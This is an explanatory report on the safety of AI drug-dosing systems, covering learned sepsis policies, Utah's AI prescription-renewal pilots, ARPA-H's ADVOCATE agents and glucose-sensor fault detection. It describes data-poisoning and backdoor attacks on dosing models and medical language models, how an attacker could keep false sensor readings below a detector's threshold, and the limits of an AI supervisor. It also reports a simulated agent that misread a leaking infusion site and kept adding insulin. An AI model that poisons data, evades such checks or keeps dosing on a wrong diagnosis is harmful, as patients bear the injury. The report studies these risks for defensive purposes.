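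Clinicians made one of these choices 21,489 times, at about 2.2% of all points, and the original AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times. The AI Clinician did better than the clinicians on three hazards, but the difference on withholding fluid (third in the table) could have been due to chance.

The researchers then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, a figure they found by trial and error. The number of hazardous choices fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' total. The policy's estimated score fell from 99.5 to 90, and the researchers concluded that it had become safer with little loss in performance.

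The reduction is encouraging, but the penalty removed only 1,150 of the policy's 20,079 hazardous recommendations. One likely reason is that each state groups together patients with different blood pressures, so the same dose can be dangerous for some and right for others. The scores are also hard to believe. A score of 99.5 on the 2018 paper's scale would mean that almost every patient survived, but about 19% of the patients in the original data died within 90 days.

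The comparison may also be unfair to the clinicians. Festor and colleagues point out that some of them probably had good reasons for these choices, such as keeping blood pressure high after certain kinds of bleeding around the brain. Staff may also have deliberately left low blood pressure untreated in patients near the end of life. The policy learns from records that often leave out such reasons.

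For the same reason, this kind of test can't find every error that flawed records cause. If a four-hour average of 72.5 includes an hour at 50, neither the hazard count nor the penalty applies to that hour.

### When someone corrupts the records on purpose

An attacker can make a learned dosing rule much worse by adding false patients to its training data. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) reports an early experiment with models that predict a patient's weekly warfarin dose from personal details, genes and other medicines. The researchers started with 1,400 real records and calculated which false records would do the most damage if added.

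At a poisoning rate of 20%, one common type of model changed its predicted dose by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. A 139% increase would raise the median dose of 30 milligrams a week to about 72. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the predicted dose still changed by about 75% for half of the patients.

False records can do harm even when they make up much less than a fifth of a medical dataset, a share few attackers could supply. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) tests an attack on warfarin records from 59 contributors. The attack adds 2% false data, slightly more than the average contributor's share. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model. The attack takes realistic patient details and switches the dose, so that someone who needs a high dose appears to need a very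 low one, or the reverse.

Typically, the models' average error rose by 29%, and the share of patients with an acceptable dose (within 20% of the right one) fell by about 21%. But one of the seven models, Huber regression, was almost unaffected. It gives less weight to records that fit badly, so a few extreme ones can't change the result much.

The 2018 researchers proposed a defense called TRIM, which fits a model, sets aside the records that fit worst, and repeats this until the result settles. In most of their tests, the model's error was within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. Müller and colleagues point out that TRIM needs an estimate of how many records are false, which a hospital wouldn't have. A low guess leaves false records in, and a high one removes real patients, who could easily be the people with unusual genes who most need the model to get their dose right. Their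 own version of TRIM searches for a suitable number, and it worked well against the attacks they tried.

These experiments measured predicted doses and harmed nobody. In practice, INR tests would catch many of the wrong doses if patients were tested and someone acted on the results.

Language models learn from huge amounts of data, much of which nobody has checked. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and Alyakin, 2025), a study in Nature Medicine, tested the effect of planting false medical information in a popular collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, where the lead researcher works, corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of harmful output. Standard medical tests for language models did not detect the corrupted models.

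The team also built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The study was about false medical statements, so its results don't translate directly to dosing errors. A product like UpDoc is less exposed because a fixed algorithm computes the dose.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026, Journal of Medical Internet Research) draws on 41 earlier security studies and concludes that 100 to 500 false samples can be enough to compromise a model, however large the training set. Many of the attacks are backdoors, in which the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a phrase or a type of patient. These attacks typically made the model misbehave in at least 60% of cases containing the trigger.

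Abtahi applies these findings to eight hypothetical attacks on health care and estimates that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and sometimes years. The success rates come from real experiments, but the detection times are expert judgment rather than data from observed attacks. Only one scenario involves a reinforcement-learning system, and that system schedules operating rooms. The figures for such systems (150 to 300 false samples and success rates of 65% to 80%) also come from simulated scheduling and workflow tasks, so it is unclear how well they apply to drug dosing.

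### Newer policies and what a trial can detect

Researchers have continued to develop learned dosing policies, and some have now tested them on live patients. For sepsis, Sun and Tang compared policies using time blocks of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. Most earlier studies had kept the AI Clinician's four-hour blocks. Policies with one- and two-hour blocks did best overall under one learning method, but the ranking changed under another. In 2023, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues found in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that AI advice shifted doctors' doses in simulated cases. They also wrote that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way.

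Insulin gives developers more feedback, because glucose responds within hours of each dose. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning system, still in development, that recommends doses from glucose monitor data. Another policy, GLUCOSE, learned insulin dosing after heart surgery from the records of 5,228 patients. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports an average dosing error of 0.9 units for the policy, against 1.97 for clinicians. In an outside group of 649 patients, the policy's error rose to 1.90 units and the clinicians' to 2.24. The policy's lead shrank by about two thirds, which suggests that some of what it had learned was specific to the original records.

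A randomized trial gives stronger evidence because it measures what happens to patients who receive the recommended doses. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports one that compared a machine-learning system with senior endocrinologists in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Over five days, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the system's advice and 73.6% with the specialists', according to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. The system met the trial's standard for being no worse than the specialists. It only advised clinicians, whereas in the ciprofol trial anesthesiologists make no dosing decisions.

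A trial like this tests the finished policy, including any errors it has learned, so it would probably reveal a mistake that affected most patients. But the average result could easily hide a mistake that affects only one kind of patient. Suppose a policy has learned a wrong dose for a condition that one patient in 100 has, and the error raises those patients' risk of death from 20% to 25%. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting this difference takes about 1,100 such patients on the policy and another 1,100 on correct treatment. The policy would have to treat about 110,000 patients to include 1,100 with the condition, more than six times as many patients as the AI Clinician learned from.

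The patients' readings would be accurate and the doses would look ordinary, so an alarm for implausible values wouldn't go off. Replacing the sensor or repeating the blood test wouldn't help either. If the hospital later retrained the policy on these patients' records, the wrong dose would also appear in the new training data as normal practice.

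## Language-model agents that renew or adjust prescriptions

A language-model agent gets much of its information about a patient from text, such as doctors' notes, discharge letters, medication lists, messages and the patient's own answers. One false sentence in any of these can lead to the wrong treatment, even if every sensor works and nobody has tampered with the model's training data.

Software can reject a potassium result of 44 mmol/L because that level is incompatible with life and probably reflects a misplaced decimal point. A range check can't catch an outdated note that a patient "takes spironolactone daily," because the note is just as plausible if the patient stopped the drug last month. Checking it requires another source, such as a pharmacy, a new blood test or the patient.

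Clinicians also often begin a note by copying an earlier one, so a result from March can appear without its date in a note from June. An error copied into five notes may look like five sources that agree. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined more than 100 million notes from one US health system and found that about half of the text duplicated earlier notes on the same patient.

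### How a wrong record could raise a patient's potassium

Spironolactone helps many people with heart failure live longer, but it makes the kidneys retain potassium. Normal potassium is roughly 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L. A level above 6 can disturb the heart's rhythm and kill, often with little warning. Doctors therefore usually avoid raising the dose when potassium is above 5.0, and they repeat the blood test about a week after a change.

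Suppose a 72-year-old woman with heart failure takes spironolactone (25 milligrams a day) and lisinopril, which both raise potassium, and furosemide, which lowers it. An AI agent manages her prescriptions between appointments.

1. In March, her potassium is 4.4.
2. In June, a stomach illness damages her kidneys and her potassium reaches 5.9. A hospital in another town stops the spironolactone, but its discharge letter never reaches the record that the agent uses.
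3. In July, she tells the agent that her ankles are swollen. The record still shows a potassium of 4.4 and spironolactone on her medication list.
4. She mentions that the hospital stopped her "water pill." People use that name for both furosemide and spironolactone, and the agent takes it to mean furosemide.
5. The agent raises spironolactone to 50 milligrams and sends the prescription to her pharmacy.

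The new prescription restarts, at twice the old dose, a drug that a hospital stopped for the patient's safety. This would be a reasonable decision if her record were accurate, but her kidneys have only partly recovered and her potassium is 5.3. If she has also stopped furosemide because the agent told her the hospital wanted that, her potassium could rise even faster.

A blood test a week later would probably reveal the problem in time, if she has it done. A wrong medication list could cause similar harm even with a current potassium result. For example, if the list leaves out a salt substitute made of potassium chloride, her potassium may be normal today but rise more than expected on the higher dose.

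### How models handle false details

Language models often accept false details in medical text. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 invented patient cases, each containing one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease. The models repeated or elaborated on the made-up detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. A prompt warning about possible errors reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, fell from 53% to 23%.

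Models may be more likely to accept a false statement when it looks like part of a hospital record. In a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2026), Omar and colleagues tested 20 models on several kinds of text. The models accepted false medical claims about a third of the time overall, but just under half the time when the claim was a recommendation inserted into a real discharge note.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models are much more capable, so these rates are probably too high for the best current systems. But the task in these experiments was also easier than the one in the spironolactone example. A model with good medical knowledge can recognize that a disease doesn't exist or that a recommendation is bad, but it can't use that knowledge to tell that this woman's potassium is 5.3 when her record shows 4.4. A better model could still notice that the result is four months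 old and ask for a new one.

AI can also put the error into the record. Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes written by a language model. They found that 1.47% of the sentences had no basis in the consultation. They rated 44% of these errors, or about one for every five notes, as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

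The researchers tried many ways of instructing the model, and the best produced far fewer major errors than average. They counted errors of every kind together, so their count doesn't give a rate for medication errors alone. Still, if a drafted note wrongly lists spironolactone as a current drug, an agent that reads the note later can't easily tell that the doctor never mentioned it.

Models are also susceptible to instructions that someone has planted in the text they read.

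### Utah's prescription pilots

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through a chatbot from Doctronic, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The system can continue an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the request to a doctor, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. Its main risk is therefore continuing a drug that a doctor should change or stop.

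Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps for renewing a prescription through an AI system. After an identity check, the patient sends a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks for newer prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. It then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether they have had the appropriate blood tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, the system can approve the renewal. It refers the case to a doctor if the information conflicts, for example when Surescripts lists a newer prescription with a different dose.

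These checks could miss the woman's stopped spironolactone. She may still have the bottle, and a hospital that stops a drug doesn't necessarily create a newer prescription for Surescripts to show. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) acknowledges that a drug can look active in pharmacy data after a doctor has stopped it. It adds that a full medical record may contain recent laboratory results and diagnoses that the patient doesn't mention.

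The memo nevertheless recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or book a free video visit, and patients could decline both. It argues that requiring either step would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions with limited information. Going without medicine is also dangerous, and the memo cites an estimate that 125,000 people in the US die each year from not taking their medicines as prescribed.

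That is a fair case for making renewals easier, but it does little to show that the system can detect a false fact. By the memo's own account, missing history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. People who renew prescriptions can make up for some of the missing information. For example, a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, and the chatbot can't (Drug Topics, 2026). Referring difficult cases to a doctor doesn't solve this because, as researchers wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine (quoted in Nonalgorithmic), "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

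According to the memo, the pilot excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, which removes some of the risk. But the list of 192 drugs attached to the agreement includes spironolactone, lisinopril and the heart-failure combination sacubitril-valsartan. All three can raise potassium, and doctors normally use blood tests to monitor patients who take them.

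In the same memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. It also proposes requiring current laboratory results for three anti-clotting drugs, and a test of blood salts and kidney function for chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It proposes no such test for spironolactone.

### What the first results show

Utah's agreement with Doctronic has three stages of physician review. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check every renewal after it is sent. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. According to Nonalgorithmic, the 250 and the 1,000 are counted separately for each group of medicines, which would keep doctors involved for much longer. In July, doctors were still reviewing every order, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready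 to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

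The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor, because a second doctor could overrule the first doctor's objections but didn't recheck the renewals the first doctor had approved. More importantly for contaminated data, the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. A doctor who sees a normal-looking history and no mention of the hospital stay would probably renew the woman's spironolactone too, and the case would count as agreement. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started its own review.

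In the other 28% of cases, the system referred the renewal to a doctor instead of approving it. Doctors considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would save patients some needless delays, but it could also remove referrals in which a doctor would have asked one more question and discovered the error.

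Nonalgorithmic gives later figures, through September, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, there were safety concerns and two doctors disagreed with the AI. If doctors reviewed no more than 600 renewals, those 13 make up at least 2% of them. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its figures for the state.

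The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page from early in the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, also reports no serious safety incidents. It rates the known disagreements between the AI and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. According to the page, an outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. With a few hundred completed renewals and doctors checking them, there would probably be few injuries even if the system had a serious weakness.

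Utah's medical licensing board has been the pilot's most prominent critic. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In the letter, they asked the state to suspend the program. The board and the state have since formed a joint working group.

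Utah has approved other systems with narrower lists of drugs. Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, but not controlled substances, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) describes two more. August AI's system renews existing prescriptions. Nolla Health's system chooses acne treatments from a fixed list of creams and gels, and refers uncertain cases to a doctor.

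Starting with narrow lists of drugs makes sense because a false fact will usually do less harm with an acne cream than with a heart drug. Under a draft state law from November, systems could treat patients without a clinician's meaningful review only in supervised pilots like these, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

### ADVOCATE and agents that change doses

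ARPA-H, the US agency that funds ambitious health research, is running a $62.7 million program called ADVOCATE to build agents that could make the decision in the spironolactone example. The companies Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc are each developing an agent for people with heart failure. They must apply for FDA authorization within 24 months of receiving their contracts.

ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) describes an agent that a clinician would prescribe to a patient. The agent could then handle some tasks by itself, including changes to existing prescriptions for heart failure and high blood pressure. It would draw on medical records, wearable devices and conversations with the patient. Hospitals would set limits on what it may do and require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. Whether a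 clinician must approve a higher dose of spironolactone would therefore depend on whether the hospital classes that change as high-risk.

The program has a good medical rationale. Heart-failure patients often need several dose increases over a few months, and many don't get them because appointments are scarce. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the program, gives increasing a medication as an example of what the agent should handle. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, warns in the same article that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight could endanger patients.

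### Keeping the language model away from the dose

Language models can make up a dose or misapply a guideline, so some developers separate the conversation from the decision. In UpDoc's design for ADVOCATE, as ARPA-H describes it, a rules system built by clinicians checks every action the agent proposes against approved protocols before the agent can act. Atman's agent also uses language models to talk with the patient but relies on a separate decision engine based on medical evidence. UpDoc's insulin app already separates the two in a similar way.

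This is an improvement over a language model that writes prescriptions directly. But a rules engine checks whether an action is right for the facts it receives, and those facts can be false. Suppose an engine allows spironolactone only if the dose is at most 50 milligrams and a potassium result from the past 30 days is at most 5.0. The table shows its decisions in five cases.

| Proposed dose | Potassium in the record | True potassium | Engine's decision |
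|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mg | 4.4, from yesterday | 4.4 | Blocks it, because the dose is too high |
| 50 mg | 5.3, from yesterday | 5.3 | Blocks it, because potassium is too high |
| 50 mg | 4.4, from March | 5.3 | Blocks it, because the result is too old |
| 50 mg | 4.4, from March but dated yesterday | 5.3 | Approves it |
| 50 mg | 4.4, another patient's result from yesterday | 5.3 | Approves it |

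The engine catches the language model's tenfold error in the first case, and the 30-day rule in the third case would have protected the woman in the example. In the last two cases, the engine applies its rules correctly but still approves a dose that could kill her.

If the language model finds an old result in a copied note, it can pass the result to the engine with the note's date instead of the sampling date. The separation between the two programs is then weaker than it looks, because the language model controls the facts the engine uses to decide. Developers can prevent this error by having the engine take results and sampling dates directly from the laboratory's system. That wouldn't help with a result filed under the wrong patient, or with facts that exist mostly as text or in the patient's memory, such as which water pill the hospital stopped.

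Stricter rules can compensate for some of this. An engine could require a fresh blood test and a pharmacist's confirmation of the medication list before every increase. But many patients would then wait longer for a dose they need, and shortening that wait is one of ADVOCATE's main purposes.

### An AI supervisor

ADVOCATE is also funding a second AI system to supervise the first. Under ARPA-H's plan, this supervisor would examine the information coming from the patient and the agent's proposed actions. It would let an action proceed or send it to a clinician, and could switch the agent to a safe mode if the agent's reasoning got worse. The stated aim is to move beyond the current practice of having clinicians approve each output. Warraich expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the agent.

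A team at Stanford University is building the system in three stages that use increasing amounts of computation: a filter for unusual values, a set of rules, and an AI agent that investigates a case in depth. For each claim it checks, the system is supposed to give reasons that people can inspect.

In the spironolactone example, the filter would not flag a potassium of 4.4, and ordinary rules would allow 50 milligrams, a normal dose. The investigating agent has a better chance of catching the error, because it could notice that a potassium result in a recent note has exactly the same wording as one from March, or that the patient mentioned a hospital stay for which the record has no discharge letter. But if the agent investigates only the cases that earlier stages flag, the woman's case might never reach it. And if the supervisor sees only the same incomplete record, it can confirm that the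 dose fits the record without discovering that the record is wrong.

ARPA-H wants the heart-failure agents to have a serious error rate below 5% after the first year and below 3% in the next phase. If that rate applies to treatment decisions, an agent could meet the later target and still make almost 30 serious errors in 1,000 decisions. The agent's selection of relevant records has to pass a manual check more than 95% of the time. Its summaries have to retain more than 85% of the claims in the original, so a summary could leave out the June potassium result and still meet the target.

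Evaluators will test the agents on synthetic patient data and then on simulated patients, and compare them with cardiologists. This comparison could easily miss the danger of contaminated data. If a record wrongly lists a potassium of 4.4, the agent and the cardiologist may both choose 50 milligrams, and the agent will appear as good as a specialist. To measure the danger, evaluators would have to put known errors into some of the records and count how often the agents and the cardiologists ask for a new blood test before raising the dose.

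## Detecting bad data and limiting the dose

Software can catch some false inputs before they change a dose, and dose limits can reduce the harm from the ones it misses. Both defenses have drawbacks for patients whose readings are correct.

### Simple checks on readings and records

The simplest defense is a plausibility check, which rejects any value outside a set range, such as 40 to 400 mg/dL for glucose. If a hospital's system mistakenly sends a glucose of 100 mg/dL as 5.6, its equivalent in mmol/L, the check blocks it. But the check accepts a false reading of 250 mg/dL, because many people with diabetes reach that level.

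A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the one before it. Glucose seldom changes by more than about 4 mg/dL per minute, so a jump from 120 to 300 mg/dL in five minutes (36 mg/dL per minute) is almost certainly false. But the check misses a false rise of 3 mg/dL per minute. It also misses a sensor that always reads 50 mg/dL too high, because the differences between its readings are correct. A sensor stuck on one value passes too, unless the software also checks for readings that stay identical for too long.

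Some sensors run checks like these before they send a reading. According to LoopKit's documentation for the open-source insulin program Loop, Dexcom's G5 and G6 sensors often stop sending values for a while when they detect a possible pressure artifact.

Records need checks of identity, unit and time. Software can match the barcode on a blood tube to the patient's wristband, reject a number that has no unit, and use the time staff took the sample instead of the time the result arrived. It can also compare a new entry with the patient's history to catch values that are possible for other patients but not for this one, such as a weight of 154 kilograms for someone who weighed 70 last month.

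These checks are cheap, and hospitals should use them. But they mostly compare one label with another, so if a nurse puts the wrong patient's label on a tube at the bedside, every later identity check will pass. Comparing the result with the patient's history can reveal the error only if the two patients' results are very different, and a potassium of 4.4 would look normal in almost anyone's record.

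### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A more sophisticated check uses a model of the patient to predict the next reading from earlier readings, insulin and meals. Engineers call the gap between the measurement and the prediction the residual:

r = measured value − predicted value

flag the reading if |r| > h

The designers choose the threshold h. Suppose the model predicts a glucose of 118 and the sensor reads 190. The residual is 72, which exceeds a threshold of 30, so the system flags the reading.

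Many designs forecast glucose with a Kalman filter, which then moves its estimate part of the way toward each new reading. The filter also calculates how uncertain its forecast is. Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues use this uncertainty to look for attacks that add a false amount to a glucose sensor's signal. Their test squares the residual, which is the gap between the reading and the forecast, and compares it with the size of error expected from that uncertainty, so a given gap counts for more when the forecast is more certain.

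Slow drift passes the residual test because the forecast drifts along with the sensor. Suppose true glucose is steady, the filter closes 20% of the gap at each reading, and the sensor drifts upward by 5 mg/dL an hour, or about 0.42 per reading. The residual grows only until each correction cancels the new drift:

0.2 × r = 0.42, so r = 2.1

After ten hours the sensor is wrong by 50, but the residual is still only about 2, well below a threshold of 30. A bias present from the start may produce no residual, since the forecast begins from a biased reading. An attacker who knows the threshold can also raise the readings in steps too small to exceed it.

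Longer forecasts help a little. Mahmoudi, Boiroux and colleagues (2017), in *Application of the continuous-discrete extended Kalman filter for fault detection*, also compared readings with predictions made 90 minutes earlier. The same drift would add 7.5 over that time. In their simulation, the method caught 93% of spike faults and 80% of drift faults (its sensitivity). It correctly passed 100% of normal data when checking for spikes, but only 85% when checking for drift (its specificity). If that 85% applied to each reading, a person with a normal sensor would get about 43 false flags a day.

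Designers can check the pattern of residuals as well as their size. With a good model, residuals should scatter randomly around zero. If each residual's sign were a coin toss, twelve positive residuals in a row, an hour's worth, would occur about once in 4,000 tries. In *Detection of Glucose Sensor Faults in an Artificial Pancreas via Whiteness Test*, Manzoni, Rampazzo and Del Favero (2021) used simulated patients to compare a test of this kind with the usual test of size. In the drift example, every residual would be about +2, so a test for randomness might detect the drift unless ordinary sensor noise hid the pattern.

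Meals are the main obstacle for all of these methods. If someone eats without entering the meal in the pump, measured glucose rises above the prediction, as it also does when a sensor reads falsely high. Tosun and colleagues therefore estimate meals and let the threshold vary over time. This should prevent some false alarms, but a higher threshold can also let larger sensor errors go undetected.

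### Working out what went wrong

A large residual reveals a problem but not its cause. If glucose stays higher than predicted, the wearer may have eaten or fallen ill, the insulin tube may be blocked, or the sensor may be reading too high. A meal needs more insulin, a blocked tube needs replacing, and a falsely high reading needs no extra insulin.

Pump alarms can detect some blockages from the pressure in the tube, but *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* notes that many infusion-set faults don't trigger them. Staff sometimes do the residual test informally, by comparing the glucose they expect with the glucose they measure. In *Subcutaneous sensor-augmented insulin pump therapy in a 510-g preterm infant with hyperglycemia*, a baby's glucose rose from 237 to 290 mg/dL despite increasing insulin doses. Staff suspected a blockage, and replacing the catheter confirmed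 it.

An AI agent did worse in *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which let language models control insulin for simulated patients. One patient was a girl whose infusion site leaked repeatedly and whose sensor sometimes drifted upward. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, replaced the infusion set nearly 13 hours after the leak began, and delivery recovered from 15% to 100%. The leak came back twice, but the agent blamed food or changing insulin needs and kept adding insulin. It requested 60 doses over three days, and the simulator's limits rejected only one. The girl's glucose never went low, but it was between 72 and 144 mg/dL only 11% of the time.

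Some systems respond to the gap between predicted and measured values without first diagnosing its cause. GlucOS, an experimental insulin system from the University of California, Davis, stops insulin when glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than it predicted. Exercise can cause this, as can an infusion set that delivers insulin straight into a vein (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, *GlucOS*, 2024). If the gap lasts more than two hours, the system alerts the wearer and switches to manual dosing.

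This is a sensible defense against unexpected sensitivity to insulin. It offers little protection against a false high, which makes glucose appear to fall too little rather than too much. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that attackers haven't tampered with the sensor, and their mathematical proof that the check works depends on the sensor's error staying within the manufacturer's stated bounds.

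### A second sensor or a blood test

A second sensor can reveal drift that a prediction can't, because two sensors seldom drift by the same amount. In *Fault and meal detection by redundant continuous glucose monitors*, Mahmoudi, Nørgaard and colleagues simulated a patient with two glucose sensors. Their system detected all 100 drifts and 485 of 500 pressure artifacts. It also gave less weight to the faulty sensor, which cut the average error during drift from 72.0% to 12.5%. The test was deliberately a best case, since the detector used the same equations as the simulated patient, so results in real people would probably be worse.

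When two sensors disagree, the software needs a rule for choosing which reading to use. An insulin pump could use the lower one, which protects against an overdose but gives too little insulin if that reading is wrong. Wearing two sensors also doubles the cost. Two sensors of the same model can also make the same error. Hydroxyurea, for example, could raise both readings, and their agreement would make the error look more credible.

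A fingertip blood test is a more independent check, and a pump could require one before any unusually large correction. For the person whose sensor read 300 when true glucose was 120, the test would show that almost no extra insulin was needed.

Li and colleagues describe a case in which such tests helped. A sensor that read too high was hiding low glucose in a simulated nine-year-old. The agent ordered a meter test, which read 50 mg/dL when the sensor had read about 94, and gave her sugar. The next morning, with the bias stored in its memory, it ordered another test, which read 51 when the sensor read about 91. She spent 3.5% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 11.0% under OpenAPS, an open-source dosing program. This was a single illustrative case, and a real child might object to the extra finger pricks.

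Glucose sensors give false low readings often enough to make confirming tests worthwhile. According to *What was new at the 2023 American Diabetes Association meeting?*, 17% of 268 hospital patients had at least one false sensor reading below 70. But the confirming sample has to come from a different source, because a second sample from an arterial line that contains glucose solution would repeat the error.

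The table shows how the main checks would handle different glucose sensor errors.

| Error | Range check | Rate-of-change check | Residual test | Fingertip blood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 5.6 instead of 100 | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Jumps from 120 to 300 | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if done in time |
| Freezes at 200 | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it, since insulin should lower the reading | Catches it once true glucose has changed |
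| Always reads 50 too high | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it | Catches it |
| Drifts by 5 an hour | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it | Catches it after several hours |

### Why most alarms can be false

As with contaminated blood samples, most alarms can be false when faults are rare. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes sends 288 readings a day, or 2,880 in ten days. Suppose one of those is faulty, and the detector catches 90% of faulty readings and wrongly flags 1% of good ones:

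real alarms = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false alarms = 2,879 × 0.01 = 28.8

share of alarms that are real = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 28.8) = 3%

Catching every faulty reading would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 3.4%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 3,200 good readings.

Waiting for two flags in a row before raising an alarm would cut false alarms from 28.8 to about 0.3 in ten days if false flags were independent. The reduction would be smaller in practice because false flags tend to cluster, as when one unannounced meal disturbs several readings. The detector would also miss every fault that lasts for a single reading, and other alarms would come five minutes later.

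Ordinary glucose alarms show the same effect. *Accuracy and Safety of the 15-Day CareSens Air Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* compares a sensor's alarms with laboratory measurements taken within 15 minutes:

| Alarm | Number of alarms | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 54 mg/dL | 42 | 5 (12%) |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 167 | 92 (55%) |
| Above 250 mg/dL | 1,023 | 903 (88%) |

The rarest condition had the lowest share of confirmed alarms. Some unconfirmed alarms may still have been useful, since a person with a true glucose of 58 also needs sugar.

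A detector can be useful even if many of its alarms are false. In *Unsupervised Retrospective Detection of Pressure Induced Failures in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, Idi, Manzoni and colleagues (2024) point out that if a detector finds the only fault in ten days and raises one false alarm, half its alarms are false, yet most people would consider it very good. The harm from false alarms depends on what the pump does in response. If it withholds extra insulin for ten minutes without alerting anyone, three false alarms a day do little harm. If it wakes a parent each time, the family may well switch it off. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* already lists pressure artifacts as a frequent cause of nuisance alarms.

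### How well fault detectors have performed

Detectors generally do worse on real patients than in simulations. Idi and colleagues tested eight methods for finding pressure artifacts. One of the best was an isolation forest, which looks for readings that are easy to separate from the rest. *Regularized Denoising Method for Retrospective Detection of Pressure Induced Artifacts* (Idi, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the expected smoothness of a glucose curve. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* describes a detector for infusion sets that stop delivering insulin properly.

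| Detector | Data | Faults found | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, pressure artifacts | Simulated | 74% | 0.17 |
| Isolation forest, pressure artifacts | Real, 36 adults | 55% | About 0.3 |
| Smoothness method, pressure artifacts | Simulated | 61.5% | 0.24 |
| Smoothness method, pressure artifacts | Real | 57.3% | 1.15 |
| Infusion-set failures | Real, 20 patients | 71.8% | 0.28 |

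Even experts find pressure artifacts hard to identify. For the isolation-forest test, each of the 36 adults wore two sensors, and experts looked for sharp dips that appeared on only one of them. The detector had readings from only one sensor, and in the simulated data its false alarms had almost the same shape as the real artifacts.

Both methods for pressure artifacts use readings from after the dip as well as before it, so they can help a doctor review past data but can't stop a dose in progress. When Idi, Manzoni and colleagues ran an older real-time method on the same recordings, it found at least as many artifacts as the isolation forest but raised about ten times as many false alarms.

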